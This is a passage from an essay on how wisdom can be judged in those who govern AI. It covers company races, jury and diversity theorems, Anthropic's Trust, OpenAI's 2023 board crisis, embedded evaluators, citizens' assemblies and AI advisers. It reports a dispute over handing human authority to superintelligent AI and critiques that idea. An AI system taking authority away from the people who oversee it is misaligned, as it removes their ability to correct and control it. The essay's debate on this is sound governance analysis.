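Scores on different wisdom tests correlate so weakly that two companies using different tests could choose quite different people. People also disagree about what they want from leaders. In one survey, respondents preferred a rational head of a large company to a reasonable one. Whoever defines wisdom for a selection panel also gains power over whom it chooses. Depending on how quickly its members want to build AI, a panel may see a cautious candidate as timid or a fast-moving one as reckless.

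Companies can partly assess a candidate's wisdom without agreeing on a definition of it. Whatever their theory of wisdom, most people would count it against a candidate if she had punished a subordinate for reporting a danger or hidden a failed test from customers. They would also mostly agree that admitting serious mistakes and changing course in time is a good sign. A panel can check a candidate's past for such conduct, which won't identify the wisest candidate but can rule out some bad ones. The panel will have to debate most other cases, and will do so better if its members don't all want the same thing from the person they choose.

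### A race favours optimists

Even perfect selection within each company might not put cautious people in charge of the technology. According to *Artificially incautious*, AI companies keep accelerating despite their leaders' fears because the leaders are convinced that others would press ahead if they paused, and expect most of the benefits to go to whoever makes the breakthrough first. Musk, for example, launched the chatbot Grok only months after calling for a moratorium on such work. If a director waits six months, the company may lose customers, investors and staff to competitors that didn't wait.

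The race would favour optimists even if every director were equally wise and honest. Suppose ten companies have built similar systems, and the true chance of an attack following a release is 10 percent. The directors' estimates of that chance vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 5.4 percent, by the same calculation as for the ten finalists. In the earlier example, a director who cared only about profit would release the system if she put the risk below 8 percent. So the most optimistic director would probably release her system, although the true risk is above her own threshold.

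If the directors all relied on the same evidence, their errors would be more alike and the effect would be smaller. They could also compare estimates before any release, and the outlier might reconsider. But competitors have little reason to share such information unless someone makes them. Choosing better directors at nine of the companies wouldn't stop the tenth from going ahead, though it would give that company fewer reasons to hurry.

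## Can institutions make up for what individuals lack?

The ten directors in that race would do better if they had to pool their estimates, even if none of them became wiser. Their average would usually be within one percentage point of the true risk of 10 percent. It would fall below the 8 percent threshold only about 2 percent of the time, so the companies would nearly always wait.

Pooling estimates helps with honest mistakes. Other arrangements can take a decision away from someone who stands to profit from it, bring in people who notice what the decision-maker has missed, or settle whose aims count when people disagree. An arrangement that solves one of these problems may not solve the others.

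### When a group judges better than its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than the people in it. Suppose 11 board members vote on whether a system is safe to release, and each is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least six members are, and the chance of that is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 0.75

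where the sum runs over k from 6 to 11, and C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of 11. With 101 such members the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. But if each member were right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 11 would be right only 25 percent of the time, and adding members would make things worse.

If all 11 members make the same errors, the majority is right 60 percent of the time and ten of the members add nothing. Most real boards fall between this and full independence. Suppose the members all read the same test report, which is misleading in a fifth of cases. Each member is right 70 percent of the time when the report is sound and 20 percent when it is misleading, which averages 60 percent. A majority of 11 is then right 74 percent of the time, almost as often as if the members were independent. But however many members the company adds,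 the majority can't be right more than 80 percent of the time, because a large board's majority is almost always wrong when the report is misleading. A second report from a different team would probably help more than a hundred extra members.

A similar rule covers numerical estimates. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

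Suppose three people estimate a risk at 2, 6 and 10 percent, and the true figure is 5 percent. Their squared errors are 9, 1 and 25, which average about 11.7. The variance of their estimates is about 10.7. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 1, which is the squared error of their average estimate, 6 percent. Disagreement helps here because the errors partly cancel. Adding someone who guesses wildly increases the variance, but it also increases the average squared error, so it may not help.

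### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Page made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value up to 100. A solver looks for high values by trying three fixed step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11, and stops when none of them reaches a higher value. In a group, each member starts where the last one stopped. Groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of about 92.6, while groups of ten solvers picked at random reached about 94.5. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

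Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes that whenever a group is stuck on an answer that isn't the best, somebody in the population can improve on it. A large enough random group will include all of those people, so it always succeeds. The "best" group, drawn from an enormous population, consists of copies of the single best solver, who sometimes fails. Thompson thought the theorem was nearly trivial, and argued that the simulation showed the value of randomness in a search and had little to do with differences between people.

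Later simulations by the philosopher Patrick Grim and colleagues support part of her criticism. When they made the circle smoother, so that a method that worked in one place tended to work elsewhere, the experts often won. Most professional skills carry over in the same way. The original result is a good reason to avoid hiring ten people with the same training, but it doesn't justify picking a safety team at random.

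Real groups also differ in how well they work together. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles and negotiating over scarce resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and a single factor accounted for about 43 percent of the variance in their scores, much as g does for individuals. A group's score on this factor correlated at only 0.15 with its members' average intelligence, and at 0.26 with their skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Scores were lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

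Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) failed to reproduce this pattern in three studies with 312 people. They found that members' own IQs explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and that equal turn-taking didn't help. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data the same year and doubted that there was a general factor. In 2021 a team that included Woolley pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, which depended more on how members collaborated than on their individual skill. I think the evidence is too mixed to base a hiring policy on either view.

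The evidence is too mixed to justify choosing board members for their social skills over their intelligence. But making sure that quiet members speak takes very little effort, and a board can't use what they know if it never hears from them.

### Should competent people have more say?

If members differ in competence, giving them equal votes wastes information. Suppose one of the 11 board members is right 90 percent of the time and the other ten 60 percent. With equal votes, the majority is right about 81 percent of the time, so the board would do better to follow the expert. The best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of that member's odds of being right. The expert's vote then counts 5.4 times as much as anyone else's, so the others overrule her only if at least eight of the ten disagree. Under this rule the board is right about 91 percent of the time.

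In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent government, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury, and that most voters know too little to provide it. He suggests trying epistocracy, or rule weighted by knowledge. For example, people who pass a test of basic political facts might get extra votes, or a council of experts might have a veto.

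Hélène Landemore draws the opposite conclusion in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She uses results from Condorcet and from Hong and Page to argue that including everyone brings in the most perspectives, and that nobody can know in advance which perspective the next problem will require. Her argument has the same weaknesses as those results, because voters who get their news from the same places make the same mistakes.

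Brennan's proposal depends on measuring competence well enough to set the weights, and voters' competence is as hard to measure as company directors'. Knowledge also does little to stop people from favouring their own side. This problem is worse in AI, where weighting votes by expertise would give the most influence to people with a large financial stake, because many of those who would score highest on a test work for AI companies and own shares in them.

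The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better doesn't entitle someone to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he imagines replying to a would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to order him to eat it. Estlund thinks authority over other people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, which is close to the standard Habermas set for norms. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so no claim to superior wisdom will meet Estlund's standard.

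Estlund still thinks competence matters, and he defends democracy partly because he expects it to decide better than a coin toss would. His point allows a division of labour in the case of the director and the hospitals. A superb forecaster has a strong claim to be heard on how likely an attack is, but her record gives her no special right to decide how much risk the patients should bear.

### A trust and a foundation

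Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to give people with no financial stake in the company authority over those who run it. This mainly addresses self-interest.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to hold them to that balance. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the original plan was for the Trust to elect one of the five directors, then two, and eventually three, a majority.

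Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, confirms that the Trust generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. But it gives a company owned by the seven co-founders a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust.

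*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on LessWrong, raised a similar worry. It pointed out that a supermajority of shareholders could rewrite the Trust's rules, and complained that two trustees with expertise in AI safety had left and nobody had yet replaced them. When Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined the Trust, Anthropic explained that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees may be free of self-interest but still have to rely on the company's experts to tell them when something is dangerous.

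The Trust has not yet had a public fight with the people who run the company. The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had one in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless he came back. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

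The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't run a company without staff. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a high price, which gave them a reason to want the crisis over. But a law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, so this wasn't simply a case of profit defeating safety. The board also gave employees so little explanation that they had hardly anything to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

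In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation too. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of it and the power to appoint its directors. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can require the company to halt a release. But at first nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation had little independent oversight of the company. And a committee that halts a valuable release may face a revolt like the one the directors faced in 2023.

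### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can find problems that a system's developers miss. After a year of building the system, developers may not think to ask what a newcomer would ask on the first day, and they have reasons not to look too hard for flaws.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" to evaluators working inside the company, and Altman promised much the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from the nonprofit METR. Anthropic sensibly reasons that it can't publish safety evidence that would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders can examine this evidence and report their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic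 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

In November 2026 OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

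| Evaluator | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI staff use |

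Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will, however, give its full findings to the safety committee of the Foundation's board, which has the power to act on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He also quotes one of Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

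That restriction matters because outsiders learn what to look for by talking to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told MPR News that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She objected that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and may speak freely only with approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

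METR has already published one assessment from inside Anthropic, on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate reason in a race, but readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. Because METR was free to disclose the redactions, readers can judge how much trust is involved.

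Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR deserves so much trust, arguing that it has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. In Condorcet's terms, evaluators who share friends and assumptions with the people they evaluate are likely to share some of their errors.

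Gyges wrote before the METR team had started. The objection about authority is stronger than the one about independence. An evaluator with friends at the company can still find a flaw that its engineers missed, but someone has to act on the finding, and under these agreements the company still decides whether to release a system.

### Asking the public

Trustees and evaluators have no special right to say how much risk other people should bear or what values an AI system should follow. Some institutions address these disputed questions by asking the people affected.

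A citizens' assembly does this with a group chosen by lottery, whose members hear from experts and discuss a question over several weekends. In 2016 Ireland convened an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its near-total ban on abortion, among other subjects. The assembly recommended a much more liberal law than many politicians had thought voters would accept, and in 2018 about 66 percent voted to remove the ban from the constitution. Choosing members by lottery also reduces self-interest, because few of them will have money or a career at stake. An assembly works less well if organisers can choose the experts or frame the question to get the answer they want.

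Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried a quicker method with AI in 2023. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, and the researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles. About half of the ideas in this set overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

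The public had little influence on the product. Anthropic used one principle from the experiment, about respect for disabled people, in its Claude 3 models and kept control of the rest. The participants were all American, although people all over the world use the system. They also voted on short statements without hearing from experts or one another at length, so the exercise measured opinions more than considered judgement. A citizens' assembly on when to release a dangerous system would be slower and more expensive, but it could give the hospitals a hearing, which no company currently has to do.

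### Should AI ever have the power to decide?

If people judge so imperfectly, alone or together, a much more capable AI might seem a better ruler. A dispute over this idea became public in November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. She added that he had also described many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

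Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) also carried his denial. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei argued AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that a society shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency. He accused unnamed rivals of positioning themselves for commercial and political gain while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

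Amodei distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He and his critics largely agree in public about the first kind, so they disagree mainly about where the boundary lies. Mills points out that Amodei described an economy in a 2024 essay in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. Amodei offered this only as a possibility, but an AI with that job would do much of what a government does.

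Supporters of handing more decisions to AI cite self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they say, insisting on driving is irrational and perhaps unethical. This is persuasive for driving because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, anyone can count them, and the passenger still chooses where to go. Deciding how to share out an economy, or how much risk hospitals should bear for a company's profit, means choosing the goal itself. Better predictions would inform that choice but couldn't settle it, and even an AI that chose wisely would face Estlund's question about what makes it boss.

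### What AI advisers add, and what they take away

People can keep the formal power to decide and still let AI do most of the judging. An AI adviser would appeal to the director because it could argue the hospitals' case before she meets them, check her estimate against hundreds of similar ones and tell her what her staff would rather not say. Models bring up possible errors when asked, and a model has less opportunity to flatter her if she consults it before revealing her own opinion.

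It is hard for a decision-maker to know when to overrule her AI adviser. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no decisions, she would be right 70 times on her own and the AI would be right 85 times. She reviews its advice and rejects 9 of its 15 wrong answers, but also 17 of its 85 right ones. Together they are right 77 times, which is better than she would do alone but worse than if she always accepted the AI's advice. To improve on the AI, she would have to reject fewer than 9 of its right answers while still rejecting the 9 wrong ones.

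Experiments suggest that this is a common problem. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but as AI improves relative to people, a conscientious director will have more reason to defer, and she will catch fewer errors as she gets less practice judging for herself. The figures also give every decision equal weight, though one of the six errors she misses might be the attack on the hospitals.

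Deferring to AI could also undo the advantage of pooling estimates. If all ten directors took their estimates from the same AI, and its errors were typically as large as a single director's, the average would fall below the 8 percent threshold about 25 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, because averaging ten copies of one estimate doesn't reduce its error. Consulting models from different developers would help somewhat, although models trained on similar data probably make many of the same mistakes.

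The philosopher Will MacAskill worries about who will shape the advice people get from AI. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he predicts that people will hand more and more decisions to AI advisers, often without strong views of their own, and that a handful of companies will determine how those advisers use their discretion. Wiblin points out that many people find it creepy for an AI to try to make them more ethical, since they would have to wonder how each answer was meant to influence them. MacAskill would like AI to have some broad, uncontroversial concern for others, so that it might ask a selfish user to consider the people affected, but not to promote a particular moral view. Publishing the principles an adviser follows would also ease the worry about hidden influence. Public input would be most valuable in choosing those principles, because a principle in a popular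 model may affect more decisions than most laws do.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. In that case, boards, voters and assemblies could still vote without being able to judge what they were voting on.

### A coalition of democracies

The institutions discussed so far operate within a company or a country, and a race between companies or countries can undermine them. MacAskill and his colleagues have explored an international project in which several countries, mostly democracies, would build superintelligence together. He presents it as safer than a project run by the United States alone, though not necessarily as the best option.

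MacAskill's main argument resembles Condorcet's. Any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during such an upheaval, and whoever controlled its AI might then face no opposition. If each of five countries independently had a 20 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, there would be about a 1 in 3,000 chance that all five did and about a 6 percent chance that at least three did. The members would also have to agree on principles for the AI, and each would want a rule against the AI helping anyone stage a coup in another member country. MacAskill adds that a single ruler probably has mistaken values and is less likely to correct them, because people reflect best when equals challenge them.

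The independence assumption is again the weak point. Democracies have tended to fail in waves, and if powerful AI makes coups easier in one country, it probably makes them easier in all countries. In a US-led coalition, the other members might also have votes but little real power, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

Wiblin's more basic objection is that the project would have to get rid of its competitors to stay safely ahead, which looks like the concentration of power that MacAskill fears. MacAskill admits to "a huge tension" and calls this the main worry about the idea. The coalition would guard against any one government's self-interest better than a national project could. But it would settle disagreements about goals only among its members, and most of the world's people, like the hospitals, would bear the risk of a decision in which they had no vote.
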